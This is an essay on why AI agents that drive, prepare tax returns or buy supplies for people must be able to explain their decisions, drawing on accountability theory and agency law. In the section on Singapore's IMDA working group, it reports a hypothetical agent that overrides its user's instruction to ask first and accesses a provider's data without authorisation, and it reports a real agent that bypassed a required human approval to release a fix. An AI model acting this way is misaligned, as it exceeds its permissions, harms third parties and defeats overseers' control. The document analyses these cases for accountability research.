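# Why AI agents that act for people must be able to explain what they did: driving, taxes and business decisions

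## Delegating to an AI agent and what giving an account means

An AI agent is an artificial-intelligence system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as driving a car, and not only by giving advice, as a chatbot does when it tells a traveller which road to take. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, and anyone else affected by its actions is an affected party. People have long delegated work to chauffeurs, accountants and buyers, and they expect those helpers to be able to say afterwards what they did and why. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists now debate whether an AI agent must be able to do the same, and what would count as doing so.

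Delegation to AI agents has gone furthest in driving. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gave 15 million rides in 2025 and was operating in 15 US cities by the end of October 2026. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites the California regulator's filings, which show 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Over the third quarter, Waymo's remote staff helped a car about four times for every 100 rides, so most rides ran without remote help.

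The figures for taxes need more care because news outlets described the same poll differently. CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* cited a poll by the software company Adobe in which about 26% of people were using AI to file their 2025 returns, up from 11% the year before. PYMNTS's *As Tax Deadline Approaches, Consumers Are Going to AI Before Filing* was more cautious, reporting that about a quarter of US workers said they planned to use AI to help them file. Much of that help is a chatbot's advice on whether someone qualifies for a deduction, and the person still fills in the form. Companies also sell products that fill in the form. In June, Gaetano (2026) reported in *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee* on an agent said to handle nearly every part of preparing Form 1040, the US individual income tax return. Intuit says that the agents in its TurboTax program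 copy data from the filer's documents into the return and look for deductions and credits.

Numbers for business tasks are vaguer. Intuit (2026) claims that "millions" of customers use the financial automations and insights in its business products every month. This is the seller's own count, and it does not separate shopkeepers who read an automatic summary from those who let the software run a recurring task unattended.

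### Three invented cases

A woman orders a driverless taxi to take her and her father home. On a straight, empty road the car brakes hard, stops for four seconds and drives on. Her father, who had leaned forward, breaks his wrist. The daughter and the company that owns the fleet are both principals, because the car drives for both of them. The father is an affected party. The forum, meaning whoever has a right to demand an account, could be the daughter as a customer, the road-safety regulator, or a court if the father sues.

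A freelance illustrator gives a tax agent access to her email, bank statements and lease and asks it to prepare her US return. The agent claims a home-office deduction of $750 for the back bedroom, and she signs the return without noticing the deduction. She is the principal, and the affected parties are the other taxpayers, who make up whatever she underpays, though none of them will notice. The obvious forum is the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The illustrator is also a forum, because she can demand an account from the company that sold her the agent.

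A bakery chain lets an AI purchasing agent choose its suppliers, and the agent stops ordering from a family mill that has sold the chain flour for nineteen years. The chain is the principal, and the miller and his workers are affected parties. The forums, which can demand an account, are the chain's owner, its auditor, and a court if the mill has a contract to sue on. The miller wants to know the reason more than any of them, but that does not make him a forum, and without a contract or a statute he may have no right to an answer.

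### Accountability and its stages

"Accountability" began as a bookkeeping word, and writers now use it for almost anything they approve of in an institution. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) offers a narrower definition that an observer can check against the facts. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. He was writing about the European Union, but AI researchers have since adopted his definition.

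A press release does not count as giving an account under this definition, because it is addressed to the public at large and its author was free not to issue it. Opening files to the public is not enough either. Bovens argues that open files may give a forum what it needs, but publishing them does not oblige anyone in particular to examine them. The forum need not be the principal, since a court can call an actor to account without ever having given it a task.

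In practice, the relationship has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did and, if something went wrong, usually why. The forum then questions the actor about gaps in the information or whether the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum judges the conduct, and consequences may follow. Bovens chose "consequences" over "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries can obtain redress for people even though they cannot punish anyone, and because a forum may also approve and reward.

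Some scholars would leave out the last stage and consider reporting and debate enough. Bovens disagrees because he thinks the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, separates being held to account from non-committally handing over information. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, takes the same view of AI and adds a step in which someone changes the AI agent, since the purpose of accountability is better conduct next time. Kun also observes that work on accountable AI tends to focus on the request and the reply and often omits the discussion that comes before the judgement.

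The bakery example shows the effect of that omission. Suppose the purchasing agent posts every change to a dashboard, and nothing else is in place. The owner reads in the morning that the mill's reliability score fell to 61, that the minimum is 65, and that the flour now comes from another firm. All of this is true, but she remembers that three of the mill's deliveries came late in spring because her own loading dock was closed for repairs. She can't ask the dashboard whether the score counted those deliveries, and nobody at the software company has to answer her. A second stage would have required somebody to check, and they would have found that the score counts every late delivery, whoever caused the delay. With a third, she could have made the software company correct the score or lose her as a customer. As it is, she can take the mill back if she trusts her memory over the score, but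 the agent will treat the next supplier delayed at her dock the same way.

It is difficult to say who the actor is when an AI system makes a decision, because the system is not a legal person and has no money to lose. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, therefore treat it as a "proxy actor", whose generated reasons serve as the account that an auditor examines. The label implies nothing about moral blame. They acknowledge a dispute over whether such reasons are faithful, meaning that they identify what actually produced the decision. Cranefield and Oren are more ambitious and ask what a software agent itself would need to take part in accountability, by giving accounts, demanding them from other agents and improving as a result. In Kun's work, the forum mostly questions a responsible party, such as the developer.

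These proposals conflict less than they seem to. Bovens's actor has to explain what was done and bear the consequences, and an official normally does both. With an AI agent, the agent and its records may be the only source of the explanation, while a person or a company has to bear the consequences. This arrangement fails if the company can treat "the software made the decision" as a complete answer.

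### One question and four answers

The IRS later sends the illustrator a letter about her return. She asks the tax agent why it claimed $750 for a home office.

The agent might reply with a bare log: at 14:02:11 it opened the lease, and at 14:02:19 it entered 750 on line 30 of Schedule C, the form for self-employment income. Even if every entry is exact, the taxpayer still doesn't know why the number is there. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, treat such record-keeping as a matter of procedure, which supplies the evidence someone can later use to build an explanation.

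The agent might instead describe how it works: a language model picks facts out of documents, programmed rules compute the amounts, and the agent enters any deduction for which it estimates at least a 90% chance that the client qualifies. That explains the mechanism, but it would be equally true of every other return the agent prepares. Williams and colleagues draw on guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, which separates process-based explanation (how people designed, deployed and govern a system) from outcome-based explanation (what happened in one particular decision). A regulator deciding whether to allow the product may well want a process-based explanation, but the illustrator has a letter about one line of a return and needs to know how the agent decided on that line. The distinction also applies beyond decisions about people's money or benefits.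 Williams and colleagues see no reason in principle why an automated car's decision to brake should not count as a decision to explain.

An explanation here means an account, in terms a person can understand, of how particular inputs and reasons led to a particular decision. Suppose an AI agent claims a home office deduction for a freelancer. It could explain that her emails to clients mention a studio in the back bedroom, that the floor plan in her lease gives that room 150 square feet, that all her income was from freelance work, and that the flat rate for a home office is five dollars a square foot. She can then check these reasons and dispute any she thinks are wrong.

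A justification is an explanation that also shows that the decision was permitted or right under the applicable rules and norms. US tax law allows the home-office deduction only if, among other conditions, the taxpayer uses the space regularly and exclusively for business. To justify claiming it, the agent has to state that rule and the fact that satisfies it. For example, it could report that it asked the taxpayer in March whether the room had any other use, and she said no.

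An explanation can be accurate even when the claim it explains is wrong. Suppose the agent never asked, and her sister sleeps in the back bedroom every other weekend. The explanation is still accurate, but the claim is no longer justified. The explanation still helps her see which fact the agent failed to establish, so she can correct the return. Williams and colleagues quote an English judge, Sedley, who made a similar point in 1994 when he said that one use of giving reasons is that they may alert the recipient to a flaw that a court could examine.

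Cranefield and Oren note an old ambiguity in the word "account". It can mean a steward's figures, which an auditor checks against a standard, or the story someone tells to excuse questionable conduct. The illustrator needs a story, because she cannot learn from figures alone why the agent acted as it did. But a language model can easily produce a fluent story, so she needs one that she can check against the lease and the emails.

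### What delegation changes

If the illustrator had filled in the form herself, she could have answered the IRS from memory, perhaps badly, but she delegated the work and has nothing to remember. Kun describes the general problem as one of unequal information, in which the agent holds the details of the task and the forum can often get them only with the agent's cooperation. The illustrator's position is more awkward because she is both the forum for the tax agent and the actor who must answer to the IRS, so she can't give the IRS an account unless the agent gives her one.

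She may also learn of the decision only through its effects, in her case a letter. If the bakery's owner skips the dashboard that morning, she learns of her agent's decision when the miller phones. The daughter in the taxi felt the car brake but saw nothing on the road to explain it. Often there is no passenger to feel the car brake at all. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of the miles Waymo's cars drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. Because people ask about a decision after it has been made, Cranefield and Oren point out, an agent that may have to give an account must decide beforehand what information to keep.

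A principal who delegates work often remains answerable for it. The illustrator signed her own return, and if the bakery had promised the mill a year of orders, it broke that promise whether a manager or a program stopped the deliveries. One response is to have a person approve the agent's work before it takes effect. Wolters Kluwer, which sells the TaxWise program to professional tax preparers, launched a version on 5 October 2026 in which AI drafts the return and a human preparer reviews and approves it before filing. How much this helps depends on what the preparer can see. If the draft shows only $750 on line 30, the preparer is hardly better placed than the illustrator was when she signed. Wolters Kluwer says that its product stays explainable and auditable from the source documents to the completed return. That is the right thing to promise, but so far the claim rests on the company's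 word.

The father with the broken wrist took no part in the delegation. He did not order the car or agree to the company's terms, and he knows only that it braked. Any account he gets will have to come from someone else's records.

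## The argument that an agent acting for others must be able to explain itself

The father with the broken wrist, the illustrator with a letter from the IRS and the owner of the bakery all want to know why an AI agent acted as it did. The argument for building agents that can tell them has five steps:

1. An agent that acts for a principal makes decisions that affect other people.
2. Some of those decisions will be wrong.
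3. Somebody has to find the wrong decisions, correct them and answer for them.
4. That often requires knowing why the agent made the decision.
5. So an agent that people entrust with such decisions must be able to say why it made them.

Hardly anyone denies that agents affect people and make mistakes, but the claim that people have to know why an agent acted needs more defence. The taxi could have braked for several reasons, and the wrist would have broken in each case, but the right response depends on the reason. If the software mistook a shadow for a pedestrian, every car in the fleet needs new software. If mud covered a sensor, the depot needs to clean its cars better. If a dog ran across the road while the daughter was looking at her phone, the car may have done the right thing, and there is nothing to correct. Someone who knows only that the car braked can't tell whether there was a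 mistake or whose it was.

People can sometimes correct an error without knowing its cause. If the tax agent had entered $7,500 for the back bedroom instead of $750, anyone with the lease and a calculator could find the error and correct the return. But they would still need to know where the extra zero came from to keep the error out of next year's return and other clients' returns.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that nobody else can supply the agent's reason reliably and affordably. If an investigator could work it out from the code and the sensor data, people might not need the agent to explain itself. The assumption usually holds for an agent that runs on a learned model, because no programmer wrote its reasons into the code. In a newspaper article excerpted in Berkman Klein Center's *AI is more powerful than ever. How do we hold it accountable?*, Mason Kortz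 and Finale Doshi-Velez point out that an AI system can't necessarily explain itself to an outsider unless people build in the capacity. The obligation in the conclusion therefore falls on those who build and deploy the agent.

### Explainable and justified agency

Before today's agents existed, researchers were already asking for agents that could explain their decisions and the reasoning behind them. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) named this ability "explainable agency" in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*. They were thinking of machines that take instructions, work for a long time with little or no human contact, and then describe what they did. Their example is a military robot that plans and carries out a mission, then summarizes it and answers a supervisor's questions in a debriefing.

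Langley and colleagues divide explainable agency into four abilities. First, the bakery's purchasing agent would have to explain which mills it compared when planning, why it preferred the new one, and what it expected from each. Second, it would have to report what it actually did, in a sentence for the owner or order by order for her auditor. Third, if the new mill ran out of rye, it would have to say how it changed its plan and, on request, what it would have done in other circumstances. Fourth, it would have to put all this in terms of flour, deliveries and money, because the owner can't use the numbers inside a model. In 2017, Langley and colleagues knew of no research that met all four requirements.

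A later book, *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice*, distinguishes this aim from interpretable machine learning, which typically gives a specialist some insight into a learned model. Explainable agency serves a wider group, including the agent's users, so researchers do best to test it on human subjects.

Langley and colleagues argue that autonomous agents must be able to explain themselves because people won't trust them otherwise. The need to correct mistakes is a stronger reason, since people trust lifts without any explanation, and a fluent explanation can win trust that an agent doesn't deserve. Langley and colleagues propose to judge explanations by how clear people find them, how much trust they create, and whether people can then predict what the agent will do. Prediction is the best of these tests, because people who believed a false explanation would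 often predict wrongly.

In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) says an agent has "justified agency" if it follows society's norms and explains its activities in terms of those norms. He imagines a man driving a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The man speeds, weaves through traffic, runs red lights and even drives on a sidewalk, though he takes care not to hit other cars or lose control on the turns. Afterwards, the driver explains that he thought his friend's life was in danger, and that getting to the hospital quickly mattered more than courtesy or traffic law.

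A traffic camera would have recorded much the same offences if the driver had been drunk. His reason distinguishes him from a drunk driver, and other people can check it. The hospital knows whether his friend had a ruptured appendix, and a court can ask why he didn't call an ambulance. The court can learn from his explanation which norm he put first, but the explanation doesn't excuse him by itself, and the court may still think he chose badly.

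Langley expects that an agent that can explain its decisions and follow norms will need no extra machinery to justify itself, because its designers can encode norms in much the same way as goals. He offers this as a hypothesis and suggests testing it in simulated city driving. He rejects plausible stories that an agent makes up after the event as explanations, and he says that opaque policies learned from large training sets are inadequate. Many agents that companies now sell run on large language models, which are policies of that kind. By his standard, these agents can't yet justify what they do, even when their answers sound sensible.

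### When people can demand an explanation

Nobody could live under a duty to explain everything. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, asked when society in fact considers that a decision-maker owes an explanation. They found three conditions:

- The decision affected someone other than the person who made it.
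- There is some value in knowing whether it was a mistake, for instance because an injured person could get compensation or because someone could decide better next time.
- There is some reason to believe that a mistake has happened or will happen.

One of their examples is an investor. Nobody can demand to know his strategy if he loses his own money, because that would intrude on his independence. But a client whose money he loses may well have a right to an explanation. She bears the loss, and she benefits from knowing whether he made a mistake, because she could sue him or take the rest of her money elsewhere.

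It is less clear whether she has reason to suspect a mistake, because sound investments often lose money. She has more reason if she learns that he never read the company's accounts, that he sold the same shares for another client with identical instructions, or that his brother runs the company. Doshi-Velez and colleagues would accept each of these as grounds for suspicion, because they count doubts about a decision's inputs, its outputs and the integrity of whoever made it. By the same reasoning, an investor who doubled her money by ignoring her instructions also owes her an explanation, because he may ignore them again, even though she has lost nothing yet.

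The conditions are a matter of degree. When an injury is serious and a court could clearly put it right, people ask for less evidence of a mistake, and when the suspicion is strong they may demand an explanation even for a small harm. Similarly, a plaintiff in the US has to show an injury that the defendant caused and the court can redress, and then allege some wrongdoing, before the defendant must answer. But the law sometimes excuses people from explaining even a decision that changes another person's life. Before 1969 an American who wanted a divorce had to prove adultery, desertion or some other wrong. Every state now allows couples to divorce without giving a specific reason, because people came to value privacy and autonomy more.

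Unlike the investor with his own money, an AI agent has no money or private life, so somebody else always bears the consequences of what it decides. The privacy that protected the investor now belongs to the principal. If the illustrator lets an agent trade stocks with her savings, she can ask for its reasons, but her neighbours can't.

It is also nearly always useful to know whether an agent made a mistake. Doshi-Velez and colleagues contrast the investor with a gambler who wins at roulette and owes the casino no explanation, since the casino has no claim against him and the situation won't recur. But the software behind an agent will face similar cases again, often for thousands of other people.

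The need for suspicion is harder to apply. The illustrator signed her return without noticing the deduction, and the bakery's owner would have had no reason to doubt the mill's reliability score if she had forgotten the repairs to her loading dock. People often can't tell when to suspect an agent if they can't see how it decides. Suspicion is a sensible reason to demand an explanation, but a poor guide to which decisions the agent should be able to explain. Nobody knows beforehand which of a thousand returns the IRS will query, so the agent has to be able to explain all of them.

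### The objection that a machine cannot be punished

Nobody can sue an AI agent, jail it or strike it off a professional register, as the technology chief of Singapore's government technology agency points out in The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*. Bovens's definition of accountability includes possible consequences for the actor, and an agent can't suffer any if it has nothing that can be taken from it. So it seems that only people can be accountable and only their explanations matter.

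The objection is right about punishment, but an agent's explanation can still serve as evidence when a forum judges the people who built, sold, configured and instructed the agent. Nobody can punish a flight recorder either, yet investigators play it back after a crash to learn what the pilots, the airline and the manufacturer did.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, convened a working group of more than 20 members of the country's legal community and summarised its discussions in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026). The group says that under private law, a court would ask what an agent knew and intended only to decide what the court can attribute to the person or company behind the agent.

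The group tested its ideas on an invented case. A user called Alice has a personal-assistant agent from a company whose terms warn that the agent may act unexpectedly and that she remains responsible for what it does. She tells it to ask her before handling anything sensitive or taking any high-impact action. She later asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent needs her details from a document hosted by a cloud provider whose service is down for maintenance. It gets the data anyway, without authorisation, which prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents. Some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. In its recorded reasoning, the agent classes this as a high-impact action on which it would normally consult Alice, but notes that she is asleep and that the class might soon fill up.

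These recorded reasons matter to everyone who might have to pay. If the provider accuses Alice of giving careless instructions, she can answer that the agent considered her instruction and overrode it, so stricter wording would probably have changed nothing. A court would look next at the company that sold the agent and the developer of the underlying model. It could ask the company why a written request was the only safeguard against a high-impact action, and the developer how it had trained and tested the model to follow instructions. The maker of the browser tool faces less risk, because the tool correctly carried out the actions the agent selected.

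Now suppose the recorded reasoning never mentioned Alice's instruction. The harm would be the same, but the court would want to know whether the company's software had ever passed the instruction to the model.

The group also heard about a real incident that makes this case more plausible. An agent had fixed a fault in a company's software and needed the head of engineering to approve the release, but he was off work in another time zone. The agent recognised that it needed his approval, bypassed the requirement and released the fix.

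With older software, a court could look to the programmer to explain what a program did. IMDA cites *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case in which a technical fault led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. One party wanted the trades reversed, arguing that the other had known of the mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, and let the trades stand. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader could have thought the trades were anything but an error. The majority's method suits a program that follows fixed rules. But Alice's agent made a choice that its programmers may never have considered, so what they knew doesn't explain it, and the agent's own recorded reasoning may be the closest thing to an explanation.

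That reasoning may be inaccurate. A language model generates its "chain of thought", the text in which it appears to reason towards an action, in the same way as any other text, and the group warned that this text may not represent every step behind the decision. If the remark about Alice being asleep played no part in what the agent did, it proves nothing about her instruction. The group left open how courts should treat such evidence. A court that relied on a false explanation could make the wrong party pay, so the reply to the objection works only for explanations that someone can check.

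Consequences other than punishment can also be useful. Kun adds a last step, changing the agent, which could mean retraining it or taking away some of its permissions. The people who run the agent have to know why it acted before they can tell which of these would help.

### Whether anyone is responsible at all

The reply assumes that somebody is behind the machine to judge. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that there may be nobody when the machine can learn. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by specifying what the machine will do. A user who switches it on is then responsible for the results, unless the machine departs from the manual,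 in which case the manufacturer is responsible.

A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement. Its rules change after it leaves the factory, and neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict what it will do. Matthias concludes that holding either of them responsible would be unjust. Society can then either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

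One of his examples is a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic how to shorten waiting times. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. His absence causes considerable financial damage. The manufacturer replies that the lift had changed its own settings to suit the building, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the delay.

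An explanation from the lift would not by itself close the gap Matthias describes, because it would give the manufacturer knowledge after the event but no control over what had already happened. But it can show whether the manufacturer had control and failed to use it. If an engineer finds that the lift had learned to neglect floors with few callers, she can ask why nobody set a maximum waiting time. The manufacturer could have set one without predicting what the lift would learn.

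Some members of the Singapore group replied more broadly that agents are now widely known to do unexpected things, so anyone who builds, sells or uses one can foresee this and accepts the risk. They added that people also choose how much freedom an agent gets, as when a company gives it a web browser. The weakness of this reply is that "something unexpected may happen" covers every possible harm, while the test in negligence law is whether people could have foreseen the type of harm that occurred.

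Liability does not generally require that anyone could have foreseen how the harm would come about. A company that deploys a trading agent can foresee that it may lose people money, so the company may be liable even if the agent does this in a way nobody imagined, by stealing from other users' accounts. Alice's case is harder because, in the group's view, her agent's actions were arguably too abnormal an escalation from everyday errands for anyone to have foreseen the type of harm.

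Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He also notes that society already uses taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. So victims can still be compensated, and the remaining gap is that nobody can be blamed when harm happens even though everyone took reasonable care.

Such cases probably exist, but a forum can't identify one without finding out what the agent did and why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that the more complex the system, the harder it is to say who was responsible. A company that claims nobody was at fault therefore needs an explanation more than a company that admits its mistake.

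### Results, proofs and strict liability as substitutes

Another objection is that people can get what they need without knowing an agent's reasons. They could rely on its track record or on a mathematical proof that it works correctly, or the law could make a company pay for any harm its agent causes. Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat explanation as only one tool of accountability, alongside statistics and proofs. These substitutes differ in how much people can learn from them about a single decision.

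Suppose that the illustrator's tax agent makes a mistake on one return in a hundred, and human preparers on five. That is a good reason to choose the agent, but it does little to answer the IRS's questions about her back bedroom. She also can't assume that her own chance of a mistake is one in a hundred, because the returns that the IRS queries are not a random sample. Similarly, a robotaxi fleet can have a better crash record than human drivers even if one of its cars braked for a shadow. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that statistics can't settle who is to blame for a particular decision.

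Statistics can, however, reveal a pattern that no single explanation would. A lender may have an acceptable reason for every refusal and still turn down more women than men in the same circumstances. Under US law on employment, housing and criminal jury selection, figures showing that one race or sex is disproportionately excluded can be enough to require the decision-maker to explain.

Doctors have long used treatments that they knew worked but couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Persuasive theories have also done harm. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because of a theory about how the disease returns, which clinical trials eventually refuted. A doctor who rejects the more accurate of two diagnostic programs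 because nobody can explain it may therefore be putting her patients at risk for the sake of a persuasive explanation.

That is a strong argument against requiring anyone to explain a mechanism. But a doctor who can't say how aspirin works can still say that she gave it to this patient because he had a headache, he has no stomach ulcer, and trials show that the drug helps. The illustrator is asking for this kind of explanation. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) describes similarly modest explanations for medical AI, such as highlighting the important text in a patient's notes. The argument still has some force, because experienced doctors also make judgements that they can't fully put into words, and medicine would be worse without those judgements.

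Accurate results can mislead people who don't know the reason for them. Rich Caruana and colleagues compared programs that estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The most accurate was a neural network, but it rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than other patients. They did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used these ratings to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that was keeping patients with asthma alive.

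A mathematical proof improves on statistics by covering every case. People trust encryption because of proofs, and nobody asks why one lottery ticket won as long as the draw followed the agreed procedure. But a proof covers only what someone has stated exactly, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that real situations are seldom that well defined. An engineer could prove that the tax agent always multiplies the floor area by five dollars, but not that nobody sleeps in the back bedroom.

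The father would benefit most from strict liability, which lets an injured person recover damages without proving that anyone was careless. US product liability law already treats badly designed products this way. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers damage from defects in AI systems that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Under such laws, it doesn't matter how the manufacturer came to choose a bad design.

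The reason the car braked can still matter, because the father has to show that the car was defective. If it braked for a dog, the car probably wasn't defective. A law could drop that requirement and make the company pay for every injury its cars cause. Some members of the Singapore group saw a precedent in *Rylands v Fletcher*, the English case that made a landowner pay when water from his reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, whether or not he had been negligent. Others were wary of classing agents with dangerous things that escape.

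The group also considered making the developer, the seller and the deployer jointly liable to the victim and letting them divide the bill afterwards. They, rather than the victim, would then argue about causes and control. This would help the victim, who is least able to pay for such an argument, but somebody would still have to find out why the agent did what it did.

Strict liability rewards careful companies, which pay as much for each accident as careless ones but have fewer accidents. Critics in the group objected that it treats the two alike and so discourages testing, and The Business Times article makes the same complaint, but both overstate the problem. To have fewer accidents, a company must learn why earlier ones happened, so strict liability gives companies their own motive for wanting explanations. Compensation is also a limited remedy. The illustrator needs a correct tax return,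 and the miller, who has no contract and no injury that a court would recognise, would get nothing.

### When an explanation costs too much

Even people who accept all this may object that explaining decisions takes time and can reduce accuracy. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, which is why new doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues and experienced ones don't. Building software that can explain itself takes engineers' time, and this is hardest on small companies. Accuracy can fall when a designer rejects a better method because nobody can reduce it to factors that people understand, or when a manager passes over an agent's best suggestion for one that is easier to defend.

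Requiring a toaster to explain itself isn't worthwhile. Doshi-Velez and colleagues imagine a law that forces a smart toaster to explain why it determined that the bread was ready, and they expect that manufacturers would drop the feature. But they think society might accept a slightly less accurate loan system in return for being able to verify that it doesn't discriminate. A loan has higher stakes, and mistakes are also harder for the person affected to detect. The owner of the toaster can see that the toast is burnt and turn down the dial, but a rejected borrower can't tell from the rejection whether the lender made a mistake.

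For decisions like the loan, it may be better to count the mistakes that people fail to catch than all the mistakes an agent makes. Suppose that a tax agent that gives no reasons makes mistakes on 20 returns in 1,000 and clients catch 2 of them, which leaves 18. A version that explains every entry makes mistakes on 25, but clients who read the reasons catch 10, which leaves 15, so the less accurate agent does less damage. If clients caught only 5, 20 mistakes would remain and the agent that gives no reasons would be the better choice. Comparing the two agents therefore requires measuring both how much explanations reduce accuracy and how many mistakes they help people catch. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and colleagues found little data even on the drawbacks of explanations.

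The trade-off between accuracy and explanation is different for a car, since no passenger can read its reasons in time to prevent a crash. A manufacturer should give up very little accuracy to get a car that explains itself, although an explanation of one crash may help to prevent others across the fleet. Often there is no need to choose between the two. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest separating the program that explains from the one that decides, so that the deciding program can be as complex as its task requires. A regulator could also demand explanations only for certain kinds of decision. Both measures limit the loss of accuracy, though the company still has to pay for the explaining program.

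The objection from cost therefore holds for decisions that do little harm when they go wrong, are easy to reverse, and have results people can judge for themselves. It fails when a mistake can damage someone's finances, health or livelihood and the person can't recognise it from the result. One agent may make both kinds of decision. The bakery's purchasing agent can choose a brand of paper bags without giving a reason, but it should be able to give one when it stops buying from the mill.

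The owner may find it hard to tell the two apart in advance. If she exempts every order under $500, the agent could move the flour to another supplier one small order at a time, ending nineteen years of trade with the mill without having to explain any order. To catch this, she would have to ask for reasons whenever a supplier's total for the year falls sharply, whatever the size of the individual orders.

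## How people who act for others account for themselves, and whether AI should meet the same standard

If the bakery chain had employed a human buyer instead of an AI purchasing agent, and he had dropped the family mill after nineteen years, the owner could have asked him why, and the law would have supported her. Courts have long decided what people who act for others must report, and what they lose if they keep quiet. These rules are the obvious starting point for deciding what to ask of an AI agent, though they require less explanation than one might expect.

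Lawyers use the word "agent" more narrowly than computer scientists do. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines an agent as a person who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The relationship is "fiduciary", which means the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. The Restatement summarises American case law, and courts often follow it but don't have to. *Disloyal Agents* (DeMott, 2007), by the law professor who led the Restatement's drafting, counts lawyers, stockbrokers, company officers and employees as agents, but not garage mechanics or architects. An agent represents the principal to other people and doesn't merely provide a service. The buyer is an agent because he can commit the chain to a contract.

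### What a human agent must report

Section 8.11 of the Restatement requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that matter to the agent's duties, even if the principal doesn't ask for them. DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* explains that this duty helps the principal control the agent. For example, a business owner can't tell her buyer to give a mill another chance if she doesn't know that he is about to stop buying from it.

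The facts include what the agent did or failed to do. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo!*, a case DeMott describes, a court held that a chief executive may have breached this duty by withholding information from her board about some changes to the pay of the deputy she was hiring. By the same standard, the buyer would have to tell the owner that he had dropped a supplier of nineteen years, and probably that the mill had been delivering late.

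The duty has limits. If the owner tells the buyer that she doesn't want to hear about paper bags, he needn't report on them. He also needn't pass on a fact if doing so would violate a superior duty to someone else. For example, if he used to work for a rival chain and promised to keep its prices secret, he doesn't breach his duty to the owner by keeping them from her.

Under Section 8.12, an agent must keep accounts of the money and other property he receives or pays out for the principal, and must show them to her. This duty arises from handling the property, so some agents don't have it. In *Matter of Djeljaj*, a man argued that a New York court couldn't make him account to a deceased person's heirs, because he had held neither a power of attorney nor an appointment to manage the estate. The court disagreed. It accepted that not every agent has a duty to account, but said that anyone who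 receives money or other things for a principal does.

The accounts must be detailed enough to check. *Walker Land and Cattle Co. v. Daub* quotes an earlier edition of the Restatement, under which an agent should record the people involved, the dates and amounts of what he received, and the payments he made. He must also take the receipts that are customary in business. The standard depends on the trade and the job, so a buyer who pays cash for eggs at a farmers' market needs less paperwork than one who wires money to a mill.

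Neither section requires an agent to explain his decisions. Accounts can show that $40,000 went to the new mill without showing why, and the buyer could report every late delivery without saying how much weight he gave them. But sometimes the buyer's reason is a fact that the owner needs. If he switched because the new mill had paid for his holiday, he would breach section 8.11 by not telling the owner.

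The owner can also order him to explain. Section 8.09 requires an agent to obey the principal's lawful instructions, and DeMott notes that a principal can still give new instructions even if she has promised in a contract not to. She may have to pay for breaking that promise, but she can still ask why he dropped the mill. So a human agent must volunteer facts but mostly owes reasons only when asked.

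The owner can dismiss an agent who breaches these duties and sue him for any loss he caused. If he was disloyal, he must also give up whatever he gained, even if the owner lost nothing, and a court may make him forfeit his pay. DeMott describes an adviser at a small investment bank who worked on four deals in eighteen months and secretly took investment opportunities for himself in three of them. Because the bank hadn't paid him deal by deal, the court measured the forfeiture by the whole period of disloyalty. He also owed the bank his profits.

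A father hired an agent to find a horse for his son, a championship rider. The agent didn't tell the father about the horse's history or that he was also working for its seller, and the horse turned out to be untrainable. When the father sued, the agent argued that the father couldn't claim to have been misled, because the law treats a principal as knowing whatever his agent knows. The court rejected this argument because the rule protects outsiders who deal with the agent, not the agent himself.

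### Why a judge must give reasons and a jury need not

Some people whose decisions affect others must give much fuller reasons than a buyer, and some need not give any. Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare American judges with juries. A judge must explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can find and challenge errors. If she says she added two years for an earlier burglary, he can show that another man with the same name committed it. But nobody can force a jury to explain why it believed one witness over another, even when the verdict depended on that choice.

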